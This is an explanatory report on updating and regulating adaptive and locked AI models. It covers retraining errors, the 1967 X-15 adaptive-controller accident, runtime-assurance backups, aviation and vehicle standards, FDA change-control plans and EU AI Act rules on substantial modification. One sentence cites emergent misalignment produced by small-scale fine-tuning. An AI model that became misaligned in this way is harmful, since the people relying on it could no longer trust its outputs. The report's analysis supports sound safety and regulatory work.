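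Halfway through 150 rounds, some participants received an update that raised the computer's accuracy from 80% to 85%. They earned more if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced new ones, they earned less than people whose computer stayed at 80%.

This can happen because of how the payments work. A participant who knows exactly when to trust the old model accepts 80% of recommendations, all correct, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. If all of the new model's errors, 15% of all objects, fall among the objects on which the participant has learned to trust the model, following the same rule earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Participants in the study could learn the new errors from immediate feedback, but a doctor who learns the outcome weeks later, or never, would adjust more slowly.

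Ordinary retraining can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained a replacement on 5,000. The replacement ranked patients by risk more accurately, but was correct in only 40% of the cases the first model had got right. Across three tasks and two types of model, this share ranged from 40% to 76%. These results are probably unusually bad, because a model trained on 200 examples is weak and a real update would seldom add so much data at once.

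Developers can reduce new errors by giving more weight to cases that the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right).

With λ = 1, these cases count twice. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them could make the new model noticeably worse. Training the new model to imitate all of the old one's predictions is less suitable because the new model also learns the old errors.

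Other methods reduce new errors at a later stage. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes earlier work that averages the weights of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes systems that run both models on each input and choose between their answers. The problem is harder when an update adds new categories. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), new errors are more likely when the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong answer is smaller, but protecting this gap for old categories can make the model worse at learning new ones.

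A model that adapts continually may differ from the version a user worked with last week or even an hour ago. Even if its accuracy stays constant, its errors may shift from one kind of case to another, so users can't learn which answers to check. A developer can measure this by running saved versions on the same labelled cases and counting both total errors and errors on cases that an earlier version got right. If the errors keep shifting, the developer can release locked versions less often, which gives users time to learn each version's weaknesses.

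## Locked models and controlled updates in aircraft, vehicles and industrial equipment

Where a fault can kill people, engineers mostly use locked models, which change only when the maker releases a new version. The argument for locking has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A regulator or safety assessor approves a product on evidence about one configuration.
2. Learning in service changes the configuration.
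3. The evidence may therefore no longer apply to the product in use.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common, because some of their controllers changed their own settings in flight. One contributed to a fatal accident in 1967, and the limits engineers later placed on adaptation show which parts of the argument hold.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968 and reached nearly seven times the speed of sound. It climbed from dense air almost into space and back within minutes, so the force its control surfaces could produce changed greatly during a flight. A controller on such an aircraft measures the difference between the actual and desired rotation, multiplies it by a number called the gain, and moves the surfaces accordingly. The best gain depends on air density.

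Suppose each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − kb, where k is the gain and b is the effectiveness of the control surfaces. In thin air, with b = 0.25, a gain of 4 removes the whole error in one step. In denser air, with b = 0.5, the same gain multiplies the error by −1, so an error of 8 becomes −8, then 8 again. With b = 0.6, the factor is −1.4 and the error grows. Real control surfaces have limited range and speed, so the growing oscillation settles into one of constant size, called a limit cycle.

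The X-15-3, one of three X-15 aircraft, had a controller called the MH-96 that set its own gains, while pilots selected the gains on the other two. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reconstructs how it worked. The controller filtered its own output to pick out oscillations at about half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gain if these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, so by design the aircraft flew close to the edge of instability. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

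The accident happened on the aircraft's 65th flight, on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

- One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet (27 km), the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.
- The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and later the loss of two of his stability dampers. Ground control kept telling him that he was on course.
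- The aircraft drifted sideways and, about three minutes after the arcing began, entered a spin.
- It came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and diving.
- Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and swung the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

The controller did not start this chain of events. Barshi and colleagues name two causes: managers had not required tests of the experimental equipment under flight conditions, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot to the danger. They list the design of the adaptive gain as a contributing factor. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the controller's oscillations in the final seconds. They judge that Adams would probably have prevented these oscillations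 if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. He apparently forgot under an extremely high workload.

Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but its safe record may have made this seem tolerable. After 64 flights without a loss, the risk per flight could still have been as high as about 1 in 22, at 95% confidence. More flights of the same kind might not have revealed the danger, because it arose in a steep dive after a spin. NASA (2015) reports that a classical mathematical technique for predicting oscillations helped explain the limit cycle. Jeb Orr, who worked on the analysis, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

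Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the X-15 accident the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few such vehicles have carried crew, so the absence of other fatal accidents offers little reassurance.

### Limits on what a controller may change

Later designers of adaptive controllers tried to prove stability in advance. In a common method, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, they look for a quantity that behaves like energy and show that the controller always reduces it. For example, if the quantity is the squared error and every step halves the error, the quantity falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, and the error must shrink toward zero.

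Dydek and colleagues designed a replacement for the MH-96 on these lines. A fixed controller does most of the work, and an adaptive part adds a correction. The adaptive parameters can move freely up to a set size. Beyond it, an extra term pulls them back with a strength of

θ · (1 − θ/θₘₐₓ)²,

written here for a single positive parameter. With a limit of 10, the pull is 0.48 at θ = 12 and 3.75 at θ = 15. The design also ignores the part of the error that comes from a control surface reaching the end of its travel. Without this protection, an adapting controller would keep raising its parameters in response to an error that no further command could correct.

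In a simulation, Dydek and colleagues cut the effect of one control surface by 80%. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the flight almost as well as without the fault. They concluded that with a modern controller all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the 80% loss was an assumption chosen to stand in for the electrical disturbance, the new controller was built to handle exactly that kind of loss, and its designers prepared it for ten points along the one flight path they tested. The simulation also failed to reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. Still, it is good evidence that the old controller could not cope with a large, sudden change in the aircraft. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky returned to the accident with a related design in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3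 Flight Revisited* (2010), and wrote that the interplay between the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might have led to the instability.

NASA took a more conservative approach with the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket for crewed missions. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017) describe the design in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*. Engineers choose the gains of a conventional controller before launch, and an adaptive part multiplies those gains by a single number. This multiplier is normally 1. It rises when the rocket responds too slowly and falls when rapid oscillations appear in the commands. In the version they describe, it stays between 0.5 and 2 and gradually returns to 1 once the problem has passed.

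These bounds come from a rule of thumb. Engineers require a rocket's fixed controller to remain stable even if the effective gain is twice or half the intended value, a margin of about 6 decibels either way. The adaptive part can therefore change the gain only within a range the designers already had to allow for. But these changes use up margin that protects against other errors. If the rocket responds 1.5 times as strongly as its model predicts and the multiplier also reaches 2, the effective gain is 3 times the intended value.

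The margin also assumes a constant gain, but an adaptive controller's gain changes over time. VanZwieten and colleagues therefore combined several kinds of analysis, none of which was sufficient alone. Simulations of ordinary variation barely exercised the adaptive part, since the fixed controller coped without it. The Lyapunov proof covered only the part that raises the gain, and only after changes to the algorithm. Deliberately extreme test cases did exercise the adaptive part, but they could miss failures that nobody had thought of. NASA also ran the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow responses over more than 100 simulated ascents.

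NASA accepted this effort because a fixed controller also has risks. In its review of launch failures from 1990 to 2002, NASA found that more than 40% of those caused by malfunctions elsewhere in the vehicle might have been avoidable with more advanced guidance, navigation and control. That category includes much more than adaptation, so the figure doesn't show how many failures adaptation alone might have prevented.

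### A simple backup for a complicated controller

A single gain is easy to bound, but a neural network has far too many parameters for this approach. Testing three values of one gain takes three runs, while testing every combination of three values for just 20 parameters takes about 3.5 billion. Engineers therefore often limit a learning controller's commands instead of its parameters.

In the simplex architecture, the simplest form of runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a trusted controller when the untrusted one causes a violation of a safety property. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* describes simplex as an emerging way to put machine learning into aircraft and other safety-critical systems.

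Suppose a neural network drives a factory truck at 4 metres per second. The trusted backup can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to respond. The truck travels 2 metres before the brakes act and 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres while stopping, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at least 6 metres from an obstacle. Changes to the network can't make the truck hit an obstacle that the monitor detects in time. The safety evidence therefore concerns the monitor, the switch and the brakes, which stay fixed.

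The backup still depends on conditions staying as its designers assumed. If a wet floor halves the braking, the truck needs 10 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 6 metres will act too late. Runtime assurance also needs a safety property that the monitor can check independently, such as the distance to an obstacle, which a laser scanner can measure. Most of the models in earlier sections do tasks like reading road signs or X-rays, and no similarly simple instrument can check whether their readings are correct.

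A less abrupt design uses a filter that alters unsafe commands instead of taking over. If the network commands 4 metres per second where only 2.5 is safe, the filter passes on 2.5. Hobbs (2023) examines how such a filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. Its premise is that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify directly under those criteria because they are complex and may continue to learn.

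The standards organisation ASTM (2021) published F3269-21, a civil aviation standard on runtime assurance. One of its appendices applies the method to an unmanned aircraft with an adaptive flight controller based on a neural network. The standard therefore offers a route for using adaptive control in flight, provided that something other than the controller guarantees safety.

The adaptive controller can also be the backup. In *Design of a Model Reference Adaptive Controller for an Unmanned Air Vehicle*, Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy pair a non-adaptive controller for normal flight with an adaptive one that provides robustness in abnormal conditions. The aircraft stays predictable most of the time but relies on adaptation in the conditions that are hardest to test. With simplex, the monitor would disconnect a malfunctioning controller, so a pilot as busy as Adams would not have to remember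 to do it.

### How far the argument for locking holds

The Space Launch System shows that the first premise isn't always true. NASA's evidence covers a range of settings, not one configuration, so it still applies when the controller changes within that range. This works because the controller adjusts one gain for each axis of rotation, and engineers understand what the gain does. Nobody has comparable evidence about the tens of thousands of scales and shifts that Tent adjusts in a ResNet-50. Approval can also rest partly on evidence about how a manufacturer produces new versions, an approach that medical-device regulators have developed furthest.

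The second premise is true of any system that changes its weights. But recomputed normalisation statistics can change a classifier's answers even while its weights stay frozen, so the maker also has to lock all the other state that a rollback would restore. Episodic adaptation, by contrast, returns a product to its approved configuration after each reset.

The strongest objection to locking a model is that test evidence applies to a configuration under certain conditions, and locking fixes only the configuration. The evidence can stop applying when conditions change, even if the weights stay the same. For example, if a maker has tested a pedestrian detector only in sunshine, those tests don't show that it works in fog. If an adapted version misses fewer pedestrians in fog, insisting on the locked one will lead to more deaths.

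This objection shows that locking a model isn't enough to make it safe, but it doesn't follow that the model should learn in service. An adapted model is also untested in fog and may have become worse in sunshine. A maker can instead restrict the product to the conditions it was tested in. For example, a car whose detector has been shown to work well in sunshine can hand control to the driver when fog sets in. This requires a reliable way to recognise fog, and it doesn't help if the change is too gradual or subtle to notice.

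Locking a model has two practical advantages. First, if a locked model's errors change, the cause must lie outside the model. Second, every copy is identical. If one car in a fleet of 10,000 misreads a certain junction, engineers know that the others could do the same, and they can fix them all with one corrected version. If each car has adapted to its own routes, crash investigators have to recover that car's exact state before they can reproduce the fault, and their findings may not apply to any other car.

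### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the main general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and recommends or discourages techniques at each level.

Part 3 of the second edition of IEC 61508 (2010), which covers software, marks the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. It makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Engineers often cite this edition as a ban on AI, but the entry covers only fault correction, and a developer can still use a discouraged technique if they justify it during safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor.

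The standard's ordinary rules for changing software are a bigger obstacle to learning in service. They require an authorised request, an analysis of how the change affects safety, and renewed verification before the software goes back into use. This is feasible for a new release every six months, but not for each update of a system that takes a gradient step after every batch. The maker of such a system would have to persuade the assessor that the adaptation is part of the approved design, as NASA did with its multiplier.

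ISO and IEC have since published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. They are not enough for class II, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. Class III covers technology for which developers can't identify such properties and methods. An adaptive part with a few bounded parameters would plausibly fit class II, while a large network with unrestricted updates would almost certainly fall into class III. The report also considers how a system uses AI, because a model that only advises an operator poses less risk than one that controls a safety function. ISO and IEC plan a further series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to make this guidance more concrete.

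### Aviation

European and American aviation authorities are still working out how to approve any machine learning in critical functions. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper, which it describes as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. The paper focuses on supervised learning and adds initial objectives for unsupervised learning. EASA left reinforcement learning for later.

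The concept paper introduces "learning assurance", planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new data. This suits learning that has finished, because developers cannot yet have found all the errors in a process that continues in flight. The paper also expects applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to record data to monitor its safety in service. Both measures address the objection that a locked model can lose its validity.

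EASA restricts even models that stay fixed after training. Its assurance levels for aircraft equipment run from A, the highest, to E, and it will initially accept supervised learning only in components at level C or below. For unsupervised learning it will accept only level D, where a failure would have minor effects. Test-time adaptation learns from unlabelled data, so an applicant who proposed it would probably face at least the level D limit.

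In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment and that the proposal is the first step of a longer rulemaking task. Like the concept paper, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Those terms describe what data a model learns from, not when it learns, so they don't by themselves exclude learning in service.

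The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The agency treats these as separate safety assurance problems and plans to proceed step by step. The roadmap sets out priorities but is not binding, so it does not prohibit learning AI.

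The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards that aviation authorities accept, have been drafting a joint process standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The drafts similarly limit the first issue to models trained before deployment and leave learning in service out of scope.

An exclusion from scope still lets a maker seek approval by presenting evidence, whereas a ban would keep the product off the market however good the evidence was. But there is no agreed method for showing that the evidence is sufficient, so the maker has to negotiate one with the authority. This can take years with no promise of approval, so for a small company an exclusion may amount to a ban. In the long run, though, one successful project can supply the method that the next applicant uses. Bounded adaptive control would be the natural first candidate for such a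 project.

### Road vehicles

Cars already change after sale, through software updates that the maker sends over the air. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs these updates in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The maker first needs a certificate for its update management system, which authorities renew at least every three years. For each update, it then has to do the following:

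1. Assess whether the update affects any system that the authorities approved, and if so obtain a new or extended approval before release.
2. Record which version each vehicle has. An identification number links the approved systems to their software.
3. Protect the update against tampering and confirm that it suits the vehicle's hardware and existing software.
4. Inform the owner, and make sure that a failed installation either restores the previous version or leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

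These rules suit a maker that collects data from its fleet, retrains a model centrally and sends every car the same new version, but they are poorly suited to a car that adapts on its own. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including any change of configuration parameters. A car that calculates its own new weights receives no package, so the regulation doesn't clearly permit or forbid this kind of adaptation. But if a million cars each adapted to their own roads, they would have a million configurations, and one identification number could no longer describe them all.

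Regulation 156 controls how a maker manages updates but barely covers whether a neural network is good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a voluntary specification on AI safety in road vehicles, addresses that question, from the choice of training data to measures during operation. The UN rules on automated driving prepared for adoption in 2026, which apply to the whole vehicle, also require the maker to present a structured argument that the system is safe, let authorities audit its safety management, pass tests and report on the system's performance in service. If those reports showed that a locked model no longer suited current conditions, the maker could release a new version under the update rules.

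### A recall by software update

The US doesn't apply Regulation 156. Makers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can press for a recall if it finds a defect. Some recalls no longer require a visit to a garage. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in the US because of a defect in Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. In some circumstances, its controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, for example by not paying attention. Tesla responded with an over-the-air update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

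In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this remedy was adequate. It had identified about 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update, and its preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed. To tell whether it reduced crashes, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autosteer on before and after the update, and how many crashes would have happened without the update. The crashes were still a good reason to investigate, because confirming that a car has the new software doesn't show that its driver pays more attention. The update was comparatively easy to check because Tesla had released an identifiable version on a known date. Investigators could separate the cars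 that had it from those that didn't and test the same software themselves.

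## Planned changes and substantial modifications: medical devices and the EU AI Act

The maker of an approved medical device can ask the regulator to review every new version of its model, which is slow, or ask in advance for permission to make certain changes. US device law and the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, both allow the second option. If the maker described a change when it first sought approval, and the original assessment covered it, it can make that change later without a new assessment. Other changes that could affect safety or legal compliance need a new assessment.

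Under this rule, a regulator approves the current model and a description of future ones. This is fairly easy if the maker plans to retrain the model once a year and test the result. It is much harder if the model adapts by itself, because nobody knows its future weights. The maker can only describe how the device will calculate them and what limits the results must stay within.

### From locked algorithms to change plans

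In a discussion paper in April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that makers of medical devices submit a plan of future changes along with the device, so that it could review both together. The devices it had authorised until then typically had algorithms it called locked, meaning that they give the same result each time they receive the same input and do not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour in use through a learning process, so under the ordinary rules the device's maker might need a new review for each significant change.

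Congress gave this idea a legal basis in December 2022. Under the law, a maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which finalised a draft from April 2023. In the August 2025 reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency still asks for the same three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

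Makers can include a plan in any of three types of submission: an application for premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices; a 510(k) submission, which shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (its predicate); or a De Novo request, for a new kind of device without a predicate. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that if the maker can't fix the faults the FDA finds in a plan, the agency may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. An ambitious plan can therefore delay authorisation without necessarily preventing it.

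The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A significant change that is not in the plan, or that does not meet the plan's testing rules, will probably need a new submission. If the maker sells the changed device without one, the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

### What a plan contains

The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. They might include retraining to improve accuracy on the same kind of input, accepting images from a new make of scanner, or adding a patient's age as an input. A maker could also plan to support a particular group within its originally named patient population once it has enough data on that group. The plan can't change the device's intended use.

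The second part, the Modification Protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. The FDA also recommends a table that links each change to these four elements. For an imaginary device that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, the table might look like this:

| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Test the new version must pass | Release |
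|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve sensitivity | New labelled X-rays from the scanners already supported | All weights, after every 10,000 new X-rays | Higher sensitivity than the authorised version, with specificity at most 1 point lower | Same version for every hospital, with new accuracy figures |
| Support a new scanner | Labelled X-rays from the new scanner, mixed with old ones | Final layers only | Sensitivity of at least 90% on the new scanner and no loss on the old ones | Same version for every hospital, with the new scanner added to the instructions |

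The test X-rays should be independent of those used for training, and should generally come from several other hospitals.

If a new version fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record it and abandon the change. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance allows a retest if the failure is resolvable, or if a root-cause analysis shows that it was unrelated to the plan. A retest is reasonable if, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but it also gives a bad version another chance to pass. Suppose a version that should fail has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the maker can test it three times on fresh cases, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the root-cause analysis needs to be strict.

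The third part, the Impact Assessment, weighs the benefits of the changes against their risks, including harm to patients and unintended bias. According to Baumhardt, it should compare the unmodified device with versions that each include only one change, then describe how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It should also explain how the planned tests will keep the device reasonably safe and effective.

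Changes made together can have a different effect than each has separately. Suppose the X-ray model has a sensitivity of 90% on the old scanners. Retraining it on more data raises this to 92%, and adding support for the new scanner leaves it at 90%. Making both changes could lower it to 88%, because the same weights have to fit two kinds of image. A maker that tested each change only by itself would miss the drop.

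### Automatic updates and differences between sites

The FDA says it will consider plans for devices whose software changes the model automatically, which it also calls continuous learning, but that such changes add complexity. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what the automatic updates may do, and recommends that they discuss their proposals with the agency before applying. The plan has to state how often updates will happen, which can range from once a year or less to continuously.

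An automatic update can fit the protocol if the testing is automatic too. A device could train a new version in the background, run it on a stored set of labelled cases and install it only if it meets the acceptance criteria. Tent, by contrast, changes the model after every batch without checking the effect on accuracy. A maker that wanted to use Tent would have to persuade the FDA that testing the adaptation procedure before release could replace testing each update.

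The maker must also state in the plan whether every device will receive the same change or whether changes will vary by site or patient. If changes are local, the maker must describe the conditions that justify them, such as a hospital using an unusual scanner or treating much older patients than the others.

The FDA's advice on test data does not suit local changes well. Testing at several hospitals that supplied no training data is a good way to show that one model works widely. But if a maker adapts a model to a single hospital, results from other hospitals are weak evidence of how it performs there. The maker needs new test cases from that hospital, and a small hospital may not have enough to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

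The FDA is open to automatic updates, but that does not show it has authorised a device that learns continuously. Its guidance describes this as an evolving area. Most of the plans it had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that use machine learning, but that category includes locked models. The number of authorised plans is not evidence of continuous learning either, because a plan can consist entirely of manual updates. The best evidence about a particular device is its public summary, where the FDA recommends that makers describe the planned changes and tests. The device's labelling should also state that it has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance.

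### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and AI in products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the maker, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

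Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

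The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. It adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

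Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. In the earlier sepsis example, the model's warnings changed the records, and retraining on those records taught it to stop warning. A provider that planned this retraining in advance could avoid a new conformity assessment, but would still have to address the feedback loop.

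The Act therefore allows a high-risk system to learn in service, and changes within an assessed plan don't require a new assessment. It doesn't specify how precise the plan must be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's analysis for the Brussels think tank CERRE, interprets the exception as covering learning from user interactions or feedback, as long as the provider anticipated its effects and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

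Schnurr illustrates the uncertainty with software that ranks job applicants. In one case, the company using it regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. In another case, the company only lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or training data. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on what the vendor covered in its original assessment.

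The answer also determines who is responsible. If a hospital makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system it has bought, it becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own patients' data therefore needs to know whether the maker planned for such fine-tuning.

Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which says that a maker who needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This helps if the change is a new screen layout or an extra input, but less if retraining has changed every weight, because few aspects of the model's performance are then certain to be unaffected.

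Even testing an update can raise legal questions. A company may compare an updated model with the current one by sending some live users to the new version. CERRE notes that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, the Act allows such tests under separate rules, with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and informed consent. Running the new version silently, so that nobody sees its answers, should be easier to defend as research, but the Act doesn't specifically mention it.

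### Guidelines and dates

The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE described them as still to come, and they do not seem to have appeared by early October. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, cover only whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

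The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* confirms that medical devices remain under the full high-risk rules, so the 2028 date applies to those classed as high-risk. Until then, medical software in the EU remains subject to the separate medical device rules, which have their own guidance on significant software changes.

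Mondaq also explains that systems already in service on these dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The provider of a device that is already learning in 2028 will never have carried out a conformity assessment under the Act, so it is unclear which document would show that the later changes were planned. A plan in the device's earlier medical assessment might be enough, but the text doesn't specify this.

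### Modified general-purpose models

The Act has a separate test for companies that modify general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no plan against which to compare a change. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

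Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

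However, the amount of computation is a poor guide to safety. The emergent misalignment described earlier came from fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples. A company that stays below the threshold probably doesn't take on the duties of a model provider. But if the model is part of a high-risk system, such as a tool that advises doctors, the test for substantial modification still applies to that system, and a small amount of fine-tuning could meet it.

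### A planned update that affects other systems

Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's exception concern changes to one product. CERRE describes a hospital where this isn't enough. The hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
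- System C watches for patients who get worse after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for patients whom A rates as high-risk, and later for the others, to avoid unnecessary alarms.
- System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this update, so by itself it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive scores that are distributed differently from those they were tested on.

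An update that makes one vendor's model more accurate could harm patients when another vendor's system relies on its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that System A used to put the risk for each of 300 elderly patients at 6%, and the update correctly lowers it to 4%. System C treats anyone above 5% as high-risk, so these patients lose their more sensitive alarm settings. If 30 of them get worse after surgery, and the sensitive settings catch 90% of such cases while the ordinary ones catch 70%, System C now catches 21 instead of 27, and six more patients get worse without an alarm.

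For System C, this is a distribution shift caused by a supplier's update. Its code and weights have not changed, so the definition of a substantial modification, which requires a change to the system, does not clearly apply. Its vendor could lower the 5% cut-off, but that would change the system, and the vendor would have to check whether its own assessment had covered that change. Schnurr concludes that it isn't obvious where the modification lies or how to divide responsibility for it.

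Article 72 of the Act addresses part of the problem by requiring providers to monitor their systems in use and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This monitoring may reveal the missed alarms, but only after some patients have been harmed. The FDA's Impact Assessment might not catch the problem earlier, because it concerns how the planned changes to a single device affect one another. Gerke and colleagues argued in 2020 that regulators of medical AI should assess whole systems, including the people and procedures around a product. The hospital example supports their argument, although no regulator could review every combination of products that hospitals might buy.

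The hospital is in the best position to prevent the harm, because it alone runs all four systems. Before it accepts System A's update, it could run the new version silently and feed its scores through test copies of the other systems. It could then detect a sudden fall in the number of elderly patients with sensitive alarm settings without needing any labels. System A's vendor would have to announce the update in advance and let the hospital postpone it, and the hospital could require both in its contract.

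### Three test cases

The rules were written mainly for retraining, and how they apply to the methods in earlier sections is often open to interpretation. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier recomputes its normalisation statistics on each batch of scans and keeps its weights fixed. Under the FDA's 2019 definition it is not locked, because the same scan can get a different result in a different batch. Neither the FDA's recommendations on planned changes nor the AI Act's rules on substantial modification address this technique. The FDA mentions data normalisation as a change that a plan may include, but it means normalising data before they enter the model, whereas this classifier rescales signals inside its layers.

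If the device already worked this way when the regulator assessed it, recomputing the statistics is most naturally read as part of the approved design, so the maker has no change to report. A regulator could argue that the device becomes a slightly different classifier with each batch, and the wording of Recital 128 is broad enough to support this. Either way, the maker's evidence has to cover the batches the device will process in practice, including small ones and ones in which nearly every patient is ill. If the maker adds this technique to a device that was approved with stored statistics, the change could affect any diagnosis. Unless the plan covers it, the change would probably require a new submission in the US and a new assessment in the EU.

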